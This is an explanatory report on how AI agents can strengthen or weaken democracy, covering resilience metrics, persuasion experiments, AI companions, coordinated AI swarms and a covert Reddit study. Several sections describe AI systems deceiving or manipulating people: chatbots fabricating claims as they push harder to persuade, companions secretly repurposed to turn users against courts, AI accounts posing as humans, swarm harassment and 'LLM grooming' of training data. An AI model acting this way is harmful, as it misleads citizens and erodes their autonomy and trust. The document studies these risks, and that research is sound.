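# AI agents and democratic resilience: how machine participants can strengthen or weaken self-government

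## What democratic resilience is and what counts as an AI agent

Democratic resilience is the capacity of a democracy to withstand, absorb or recover from pressures that would erode self-government. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and adjusting its plan to what it finds. In the mid-2020s, companies began to sell agents that can hold a conversation, search the web, fill in forms and write letters. Citizens, campaigners and civil servants do much the same things in self-government, so agents could make that work easier or push people out of it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, set out both possibilities in an essay, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), whose framework is a useful starting point.

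### Resilience and how to measure it

AI agents are arriving as democracy declines. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores the world's political systems with help from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of the world's people (2.2 billion) lived in democracies at the end of 2025, down from 50% in 2005. The share living in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures check the executive and the law protects civil liberties, fell from 17% to 7% over the same period.

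The decline looks smaller when counted by country instead of by population. There are 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and the number of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016. The population share changes more because a few huge countries dominate it. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds elections without meeting the minimum standards of democracy, and in 2025 it downgraded the United States from liberal to electoral democracy. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries, including Indonesia, in a grey zone between democracy and autocracy, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

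Merkel and Lührmann (2021), in *Resilience of democracies*, call a democracy resilient if its institutions, politicians and citizens can prevent internal and external threats or respond to them. In their account, a resilient democracy may withstand the pressure unchanged, adapt through internal reform, or recover afterwards, so long as it keeps its democratic character throughout. They look for resilience on four levels: the political community, institutions, actors and citizens. Merkel (2023), in *What is Democratic Resilience and How Can We Strengthen It?*, adds that damage on one level can spread quickly to the others. Some scholars ask for more than survival, and *Democratic resilience in Europe and its limits* adds a stage in which a country goes on to improve its democratic practices. Resilience is not good in itself, since a dictatorship can also be resilient, for instance by using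 its army against the opposition, as Fuchs (2026) points out in *What is and how do we achieve a resilient digital democracy?*

Definitions like these are hard to test. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) made democratic resilience measurable by splitting it into two stages. A democracy shows *onset resilience* if no substantial decline begins. If one does begin, the country can still show *breakdown resilience* by stopping short of autocracy, as South Korea did between 2008 and 2016. They count a decline as substantial when a country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by at least 0.01 in a year and by at least 0.10 over the whole episode.

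Between 1900 and 2019 they found 96 such episodes in 4,374 country-years of democracy at risk. A democracy therefore had about a 98% chance of avoiding the start of a decline in any given year, but the risk adds up over time. Since 1993 there have been 59 onsets in 2,188 country-years, or 2.7% a year. If every democracy faced that risk every year, only about half would get through 25 years without a decline. The actual record is close to this. Nord and Lindberg report in a January 2025 V-Dem Institute policy brief that 54% of democracies have had no decline since 1994.

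The second stage is much more dangerous. Of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23%) ended without a breakdown. Boese and colleagues found that strong courts and a long history of democracy are associated with resilience at both stages, whereas wealth is associated only with avoiding the onset of decline. These are correlations, but they suggest that wealth may not protect a country once decline has begun.

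Nord and Lindberg add a third kind, "bounce back" resilience, in which a country returns to democracy soon after losing it. They find that 46% of the declines that began in democracies since 1900 ended this way. Whether such recoveries last is disputed. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994 and concludes that almost all failed to sustain the recovery. If that is right, preventing a decline is much more valuable than hoping to reverse one.

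### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Alone, the model can only answer prompts, and it carries no memory from one exchange to the next. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with other software, known as scaffolding. Lazar and Cuéllar write that agents "fuse perception, memory, planning, and tool use".

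Suppose a tenants' association asks an agent to oppose the demolition of a housing block. The association is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Perceptual scaffolding gives the model the instruction, the council's planning notice and any web pages the agent opens. The model works out what to do next. Action scaffolding converts its output into commands that other programs can run, such as a search, a calculation or the submission of a form. Cognitive scaffolding stores earlier results, keeps track of the plan and may check drafts for errors. If the council's website rejects the objection because it lacks a reference number, the agent receives that message as a new perception, looks for the number and tries again. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot that only answers questions. An experiment in which a model only talks to a voter therefore tests just one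 of an agent's abilities.

Agents differ in how much they do without supervision. Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish *task-autonomy*, the ability to complete a given task without step-by-step instruction, from *role-autonomy*, the ability to fill a whole job, including choosing the tasks. The agent in the example has task-autonomy because it can file the objection unaided. It would need role-autonomy to run the association's campaign, which includes deciding whether to object at all, when to compromise and which issue to take up next. The difference is one of degree. Lazar and Cuéllar restrict their analysis to agents that perform a wide range of digital tasks at the level of a competent or expert human but still depend on people to start or oversee them.

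That description fits the leading agents of late 2026 fairly well. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI described a system that handles well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under the direction of people, who still set the priorities.

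### What is at stake besides elections

Lazar and Cuéllar think that judging agents by whether they change who wins elections, or help turn a democracy into an autocracy, misses too much. So many things shape a national election that it is hard to isolate the effect of one technology, and if a tool favours one party this year, its rivals will probably have it by the next. Citizens can also lose control of their government while voting goes on as before. In the United States, for example, Nord and colleagues report that the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the electoral parts of the index stayed stable.

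Lazar and Cuéllar start from the values that democratic institutions should serve. One is a proper mix of participation and delegation. People who give up an evening for a public meeting show how much they care about the matter, learn something by going, and leave less room for an intermediary to water down what they want. But nobody can attend every meeting, and modern government needs expertise, so citizens hand much of the work to representatives and officials. Agents could help with either participation or delegation, but Lazar and Cuéllar hold that people must set the agenda and make the final choice.

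The other value is the set of freedoms that self-rule needs: freedom of thought, speech, association and assembly, the right to vote and stand for office, and a government with real power to carry out what voters chose. These must exist in practice as well as in law. If international banks dictate a government's budget, for example, its citizens can vote freely but their votes decide very little. Freedom of thought likewise requires both the absence of punishment and *cognitive autonomy*, the capacity to form beliefs and choices one would endorse on reflection, free of covert manipulation.

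I would not call this standard precise, and neither would its defenders; a broad standard of this kind has a cost.

 

Boese and colleagues can say when a decline begins because they use a numerical threshold. Nobody has a comparable threshold for a loss of cognitive autonomy, and a determined critic could find some democratic harm in almost any new product. A claim of harm is therefore credible only to the extent that someone can identify the mechanism, the freedom it damages and the size of the effect.

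### Specific effects instead of a forecast

Lazar and Cuéllar call their method anticipatory ethics, which means working out which ethical problems a technology is likely to raise while its designers can still change it. They claim only that particular features of the technology make particular harms or benefits more likely in the world as it is. They do not try to predict whether agents will leave democracy better or worse off overall, because that would require estimating how likely every effect is and how much it matters, while companies keep redesigning the systems and societies change for other reasons.

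The low cost of running an agent makes it more likely that a political movement will use machines to befriend and then steer thousands of people, which no movement could afford to do with human staff. It also makes it more likely that someone facing an abusive lawsuit will have expert advice. Regulators can get a better idea of what to restrict and what to fund by assessing these effects separately than by adding them together. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the question of whether AI is good or bad for democracy too simplistic. It argues that AI already selects news and informs the decisions of public offices, so the open question is how to use it and on whose terms.

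The method lists hazards and opportunities but does not rank them. A parliament deciding whether to admit agents to public consultations must weigh them against one another, and the measurements it needs to do so were often missing in 2025. Lazar and Cuéllar concede, for example, that nobody yet knew how effectively AI companions could manipulate the people attached to them.

Their caution also reflects the poor record of earlier predictions. In the early days of generative AI, many commentators argued that synthetic text, images and video would bring down democracies. In 2025, Lazar and Cuéllar judged that synthetic content had so far proved more or less irrelevant, because democratic institutions were under threat from so many other directions. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had earlier claimed that it could manipulate voters at will, which now looks like exaggerated advertising, and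 research has arguably not borne out the older fear that personalised feeds would seal people into "filter bubbles". In each case the forecasters inferred harm to society from what a technology could do, without considering the rest of political life, including how hard it is to get anyone to change their vote.

This record gives us good reason to distrust any argument that predicts the fall of a government from an agent's abilities alone, but much less reason to think agents are harmless. Most of the failed predictions concerned one-way messages, whereas an agent can answer objections, remember earlier conversations and take actions of its own. Experiments are needed to show whether these abilities make agents more influential. Even content that doesn't change an election can leave people unsure whether they are talking to a person. The explanation that synthetic content mattered so little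 because democracies had worse problems also offers little reassurance.

### The steps of self-government

The political theorist Mark Warren, on whom Lazar and Cuéllar draw, names three problems that a democracy must solve: including people, forming a collective agenda and will, and making decisions together. These problems suggest where to look for specific effects. A finer division breaks the process into stages, from the public's first opinions to the execution of its decisions. A city considering a charge on cars entering its centre can serve as an example.

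Residents first form opinions about the charge from their own experience and from what they read and hear, some of which may come from agents. They also judge what other people think. A shopkeeper who supports the charge but believes the whole street opposes it may keep quiet. Agents that pose as residents could create a false impression of public opinion, which can do harm even if it changes nobody's mind about the charge.

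Then residents tell the government what they want, through letters, surveys and formal consultations. Officials have to work out how many people the messages represent, which becomes harder once an agent can write a thousand of them. Some residents also deliberate by meeting opponents, hearing their reasons and perhaps revising their own. When citizens discuss what they should do together and come to a shared view, theorists call the process *will-formation*. An agent might moderate the meeting or check the facts that people cite.

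Most residents will not attend any meetings. Councillors and associations usually represent them, though an agent could in principle state a resident's views or bargain on their behalf. Finally, officials carry out the city's decision by sending bills, hearing appeals and granting exemptions. They can refuse an unlawful order, but this check may weaken if agents replace them.

The steps are listed in this order for convenience. In real politics, several happen at once, and the process often returns to earlier ones. A mistake at one step also affects later steps, so a council that misreads its consultation may efficiently carry out a policy that few people wanted. Residents then see what the charge does to their own streets and start forming opinions again.

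## How conversation with an AI changes political views

A resident deciding whether to support a road charge can hear the arguments from neighbours, newspapers and campaign leaflets, and now also from an AI program that replies to her. The failed predictions about AI and elections mostly concerned one-way messages, so it matters whether a conversation changes more minds than a leaflet does. Several research teams have measured this on tens of thousands of people.

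### Conversation compared with one-way messages

The experiments have much the same design. Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat in writing with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. The effect is the difference in points between their average rating after the chat and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. A five-point effect may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, and it does not mean five extra votes in every hundred.

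*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether talking with an AI changes political views. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading its message did, and the gap for the larger GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Conversation was thus roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than text from the same model.

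In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial issues in the United States and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments deserve more weight here because their much larger samples could detect a three-point difference, which a smaller study can easily miss.

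The two teams largely agree that tailoring a message to its reader adds little. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one. These results give little support to the old fear that a machine would sway each voter by finding a personal weakness.

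Training after the initial stage mattered more than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size but differed in this later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, whereas a tenfold increase in computing power predicted a gain of only 1.6. The researchers also had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn from a small open model, one that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a capable persuader without permission from a large AI company.

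### Voters and candidates

Most people have thought more about a presidential candidate than about a particular housing policy, so their views of candidates may be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covered the 2024 American national election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish ones. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. They instructed the chatbots to stay respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views (summarised in Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*).

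Chatbots had modest effects on American voters. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was still roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The experiments also differed in date and instructions, so differences between the countries' voters may not fully explain the gap.

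Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans whose chatbot favoured Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose her than those whose chatbot favoured Trump. In Canada the gap was 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. These figures overstate what one campaign could achieve, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the other side. Harris gained 2.1 points and Trump gained 1.4 compared with what the same Americans had said before the chat.

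Part of the American gain came from turnout. Each chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among its candidate's supporters by two to three points, and neither discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting.

### AI against expert humans

These numbers do not show whether a skilled human could be as persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. Participants chatted in writing with a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which.

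To find strong opponents, the team held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm and recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

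| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The highest estimated persuasive effect of any one person was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI models in the first two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

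In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the chat. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

The setting favoured the machine in some ways. Language models do best in written chat. The human persuaders were writing to strangers, and the software stopped them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A councillor talking to a constituent who has known her for years might do much better.

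### The number of claims

The leading explanation for AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters is that it supplies more information in the same conversation. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims over a whole conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The team then made the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep its messages to roughly the length of a debater's. Its claims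 fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of less than two points either way.

Participants' ratings of their partner fit this account. When the AI had to slow down, they rated it about 12 points lower both for strong arguments and for teaching them something, and about 7 points lower for making them feel understood. The slower AI also seemed more human to them.

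The 2025 experiments also suggest that chatbots persuade more when they use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling it to be persuasive. "Moral reframing", which ties an argument to the listener's values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on patient, non-judgmental exchange, both come from the psychology of persuasion, and both did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. In Canada, when Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts, its gain in votes fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5.

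The reason quantity works is less clear. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. Only this last possibility is an obvious threat to cognitive autonomy, because it is good for democracy when citizens change their minds after learning a relevant fact. Results from the slowed-down AI cannot show which explanation is right, because the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together.

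### How accurate the claims are

That defence works only if the facts are true. Across the 2025 British experiments, an automated checker rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every setting chosen to maximise persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Almost 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

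The errors appear to result from producing more claims. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts to fabricate, Waldron reports. If he is right, a campaign could mislead many voters without anyone intending to.

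Listeners do not seem to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had made things up, and false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. This is the most worrying of the results because the usual protection against bad arguments is that listeners can spot them.

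In all three countries where Lin and colleagues tested candidates, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when the team gave them the opening messages of American participants. However, a low accuracy score can reflect slant as well as falsehood, because the checker also marked down opinion. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, largely because both were one-sided. Still, a politically balanced panel of 801 Americans agreed on average with the checker's verdict on all 80 statements they reviewed, so partisan bias in the checker is unlikely to explain the difference between the sides.

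### How long the change lasts

One month after the first British conversations, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The American evidence is weaker. Lin and colleagues contacted their participants again after more than a month and fitted an equation of this form:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × original opinion

The researchers estimated b, the share of a person's immediate change that is still present later, at 0.34, so about a third of the shift in candidate preference seemed to last. But the equation tracks people whose preferences changed for any reason, so it loses some of the protection that random assignment gives. A direct comparison of the two groups at follow-up found a difference of similar size, but it could have been due to chance. The researchers argue that this test had too few people to detect such a small effect, and their simulations support that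 explanation. The result is best read as suggestive.

In the longest follow-up, the effects had mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

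The effect of a single chat is thus small by the following year. But if a campaign reaches people in the last weeks before a vote, a substantial part of the effect may last until polling day.

### AI companions and the wish for approval

All of these experiments brought strangers together for a few minutes. An AI companion is a chatbot built for a lasting personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or partner, and the argument that it endangers democracy rests on the influence this relationship gives it. People give more weight to a claim from someone they trust than to the same claim from a stranger. If they also admire that person, they may come to hold a view because it will win that person's approval. Anyone who wants to steer a voter therefore has reason to befriend the voter first. This takes months of attention and may fail, but the low cost of running an agent makes it more practical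 to try.

Suppose a movement wants to turn a lonely man against his country's courts. There are three ways it could go about this:

- **Proxy.** An organiser starts the friendship himself and then lets an AI write the daily messages in his name. He steps back in only at decisive moments.
- **Full autonomy.** The AI poses as a human friend from the first message and runs the whole effort without supervision.
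- **Later takeover.** The man knowingly befriends a commercial companion. The movement afterwards gains control of it, perhaps by buying the company, and secretly changes what it encourages him to believe.

The last of these is the hardest to guard against because the man knew from the start that he was talking to a machine, but not that its purpose had changed. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves would help only in the first two cases.

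People become strongly attached to AI companions, and decades of research show that they formed attachments and disclosed secrets even to very simple chatbots. Whether anyone can use that attachment to gain political influence is still unproven. A realistic test would require researchers to befriend people and then manipulate them, which is hard to defend ethically.

The experiments with strangers offer only indirect evidence about AI companions. Participants in the charity study rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on everything else, perhaps because it had convinced them. Warmth did not explain AI's lead on policy questions, so a companion would have to work largely by other means. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective, as when friends urge each other to vote. A companion talks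 to its user every day, so it could renew an effect that would otherwise fade, but nobody can infer from a single conversation whether the effects of a hundred would add up.

### Chatbots as a source of information for voters

Many people who discuss politics with an AI have asked it a question and are not the target of a campaign. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, but only some of their conversations concern politics, so that total is a poor guide to how many voters consult a chatbot before they vote.

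Early evidence on using AI to learn about politics is fairly encouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversational AI raised political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. This counters the fear that chatbots leave voters worse informed than a search engine would, but it also means that people who would otherwise have searched learn nothing extra. The benefit would go mainly to people who would not have searched at all because they find it too slow or confusing.

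Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In another study that Waldron describes, their arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among participants who thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments themselves changed people's minds. But other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

Chatbots can shift political attitudes even when the user asks an ordinary question and nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade, which is one reason to test them for political even-handedness. The fair comparison is with whatever the voter would otherwise have read. A chatbot that gets one claim in five wrong is a poor substitute for a careful public broadcaster, but it may be an improvement on a partisan leaflet.

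### From the survey to the election

Rand told Scientific American that the 2025 findings challenge the belief that political minds are extremely hard to change. Participants in the experiments did change their views, but they were paid to talk to the AI and gave it their attention for around ten minutes. A campaign would first have to persuade busy people to open the chat, which Rand considers difficult. Those least interested in politics are probably the least likely to agree.

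Suppose one voter in twenty has such a conversation just before polling day and responds as the American participants did. The pro-Harris chatbot raised her stated vote by 2.1 percentage points, so her share across the electorate would rise by roughly 0.1 points. If her opponent's chatbot reached as many voters, its 1.4-point effect would cancel about two-thirds of that gain. If the effects were as large as in Canada, one side alone would gain about 0.3 points. Such shifts can decide a very close race but fall far short of control over the electorate.

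The calculation also suggests that a campaign would try to reach more people, since it could reach many more but can do little to make an already persuasive AI better. Messaging apps are the obvious route because campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and volunteers used to have to answer the replies. Press reports describe campaigns that now use AI to hold these two-way conversations. The company Convos has published a case study of its work in the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, though a company's account of its own product is weak evidence. A convincing field experiment would offer the AI conversation to a random half of the voters on a list and compare what both halves did at the election, including voters who ignored the message.

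Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them gives people limited protection. Participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). But they changed their minds despite the warning, and so did the later British participants, who did not know whether their partner was human. In separate research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

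An AI's effect on people's attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on their actions. Conversations full of facts are good at changing attitudes, but Hackenburg and colleagues found in earlier work that they are less effective at getting people to take political action. In the charity experiment, the AI was told to explain what each donation would achieve, and the sum at stake was a pound. Neither result is much evidence of whether a person will vote.

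Competing AI campaigns will not always cancel each other out. A small charity could use a cheap AI to compete with a better-funded opponent, but a rich campaign could pay to reach more people, and a company that supplies both sides could decide which positions its models will argue for. Some contests also lack two well-organised campaigns. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points among the better informed. AI persuasion is therefore more likely to decide a local referendum, with one active campaign and voters who have barely heard of the question, than a presidential election.

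## How coordinated agents imitate public agreement

A persuasive conversation changes what one person thinks about an issue. But people also act on what they believe everyone else thinks, like the shopkeeper who keeps quiet about supporting the road charge. Someone who wants to stop the charge could make the street appear to oppose it instead of arguing against it. An *AI swarm* consists of many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt to pursue one campaign goal. It can produce *synthetic consensus*, the false appearance that many independent people agree when the accounts are under common control. Agents can also shift a group's opinion openly, but a swarm works only while readers believe its accounts belong to separate people.

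### From botnets to swarms

Political operators faked public agreement long before language models existed. Some used botnets, which are sets of automated accounts that repeat a message until a platform's ranking software treats it as popular. Others paid people to run the accounts, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did on Twitter around the 2016 American election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) recount this case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the lack of a detected effect on votes does not prove that it failed.

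These operations were either expensive, because convincing posts needed paid staff, or easy to recognise, because cheap scripts repeated themselves. Schroeder and colleagues argue that language models remove this trade-off. They define a swarm as a set of accounts that each keep an identity and a memory, pursue a shared objective in different voices, and adjust to other users' reactions in real time. These accounts need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

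In the dispute over the road charge, a botnet would post one slogan from 500 accounts. A swarm might include one account posing as a nurse worried about driving to her night shift, and another posing as a pensioner that chatted about football on the local forum for months before mentioning the charge. Both would answer objections. If complaints about cost drew more sympathy than complaints about fairness, the other accounts would start posting about cost.

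Much of what the press calls AI propaganda is simpler than this. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks for Africa, arrange the possibilities on a ladder:

- **AI-assisted content.** People use a model to write, translate or vary their messages.
- **Coordinated personas.** Many accounts have distinct identities, but people still largely direct them.
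- **Adaptive campaigns.** The agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets and coordinate with less supervision.
- **Goal-revising swarms.** The agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and share out the work among themselves. The paper treats this level as speculative.

The volume of AI-written text is a poor indicator of where an operation stands on the ladder. For example, a person who uses a chatbot to run 50 fake accounts is running a cheaper version of the old troll farm.

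### Why independent voices matter

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why a crowd can judge better than its members. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of people, n, who answer a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with probability p, and they judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

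where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the crowd grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero, so a larger crowd is more reliably wrong.

Much of this benefit disappears when people make the same mistakes, for instance because they all read the same newspaper. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The *effective number of voices*, meaning how many independent opinions a set of correlated opinions is worth, is

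n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If each opinion has an error variance of v, the average of n independent opinions has an error variance of v/n. A positive correlation of r between each pair of errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the crowd is only as reliable as a smaller one of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions.

Even a small correlation between opinions greatly reduces the number that count as independent. With r = 0.05, 1,000 opinions are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Adding another 1,000 hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. If one operator decides what all the accounts will claim, r is close to 1 and 1,000 accounts are equivalent to about one independent opinion, so a reader who counts each account separately greatly overestimates how many people agree.

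Suppose 101 independent people each have a 0.55 chance of being right, and an observer goes by the majority view. An operator can then mislead the observer by adding a small number of fake accounts that always take the wrong side.

| Fake accounts | Total voices | Correct voices needed | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 51 | 84% |
| 10 | 111 | 56 | 50% |
| 20 | 121 | 61 | 16% |

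The fakes are effective because correct answers have only a small lead among honest participants. On average, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by n(2p − 1), or about ten people in this case, so ten fakes are enough to cancel the lead. If each person were right 60% of the time, the operator would need about 20. For a larger crowd with the same p, the operator needs proportionally more fakes. That used to protect large crowds, when each convincing account required a member of staff.

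The example exaggerates in some respects. Real people are never fully independent. If the 101 people's errors had a correlation of 0.05, their majority would be right only about two-thirds of the time without any fakes, and 20 fakes would cut that to about a third. Opposing campaigns may also run fake accounts that partly cancel each other out. The model also gives every voice equal weight, whereas most posts online reach almost nobody.

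The fakes also cannot vote. The table describes an observer who judges opinion by counting voices, such as a councillor scrolling through comments or a journalist gauging the public mood. In Africa, an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, and Schroeder and colleagues warn in their paper on the continent that journalists and politicians there may mistake agreement among internet users for national opinion. Radio can then spread a false impression to people who are offline, without the clues that might have exposed it.

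A swarm can change the result of a secret ballot only by influencing real voters. If the fakes had lowered each person's chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.45, the real majority would be correct only 16% of the time, even if nobody counted the fakes. The model does not show whether they would have that effect. It also assumes that a right answer exists, but many political questions depend on what people want. On those questions, a swarm misleads citizens about what others want, which may discourage people like the shopkeeper from speaking up.

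### Harassment, polluted data and distrust

A swarm can do damage without convincing anyone. Schroeder and colleagues describe harassment in which thousands of personas abuse a journalist, politician or dissident and adapt to the replies. The attack looks spontaneous, and the target may have left public life before investigators discover that it was coordinated. Less sophisticated attempts already occur. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The models refused to write attacks on him, but that does not stop someone from using another company's model.

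Swarms could also contaminate the training data of future AI systems. Developers train language models on text from the web, so an operator can publish the same story on many sites in the hope that a model will learn it, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates its articles across hundreds of domains, has a poor interface and attracts few human readers. Schroeder and colleagues infer that it is aimed mainly at the software that collects training data. If the tactic works, a voter who consults a chatbot to get away from the noise of social media may find the same fabricated agreement in its answers.

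The most general harm they list is distrust. Once people suspect that much of what they read comes from machines, they may retreat into private groups or pay attention only to celebrities and verified accounts. Opponents may dismiss ordinary people as bots. Some operators might welcome exposure, because news of a fake crowd makes people doubt real ones.

The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. Harassment and the mass duplication of articles have clear precedents, but the retreat from public debate is mostly a prediction. Schroeder and colleagues describe their pathways to harm as conditional. They note that smaller communities may have better conversations, and that a return to accountable news outlets could make democracy more resilient. Platforms also have some reason to act because they lose money when users leave.

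### A covert experiment and a cache of documents

The best-known test of AI accounts in a real political forum was unethical. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

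The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some users had confided in an AI account posing as a fellow victim. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

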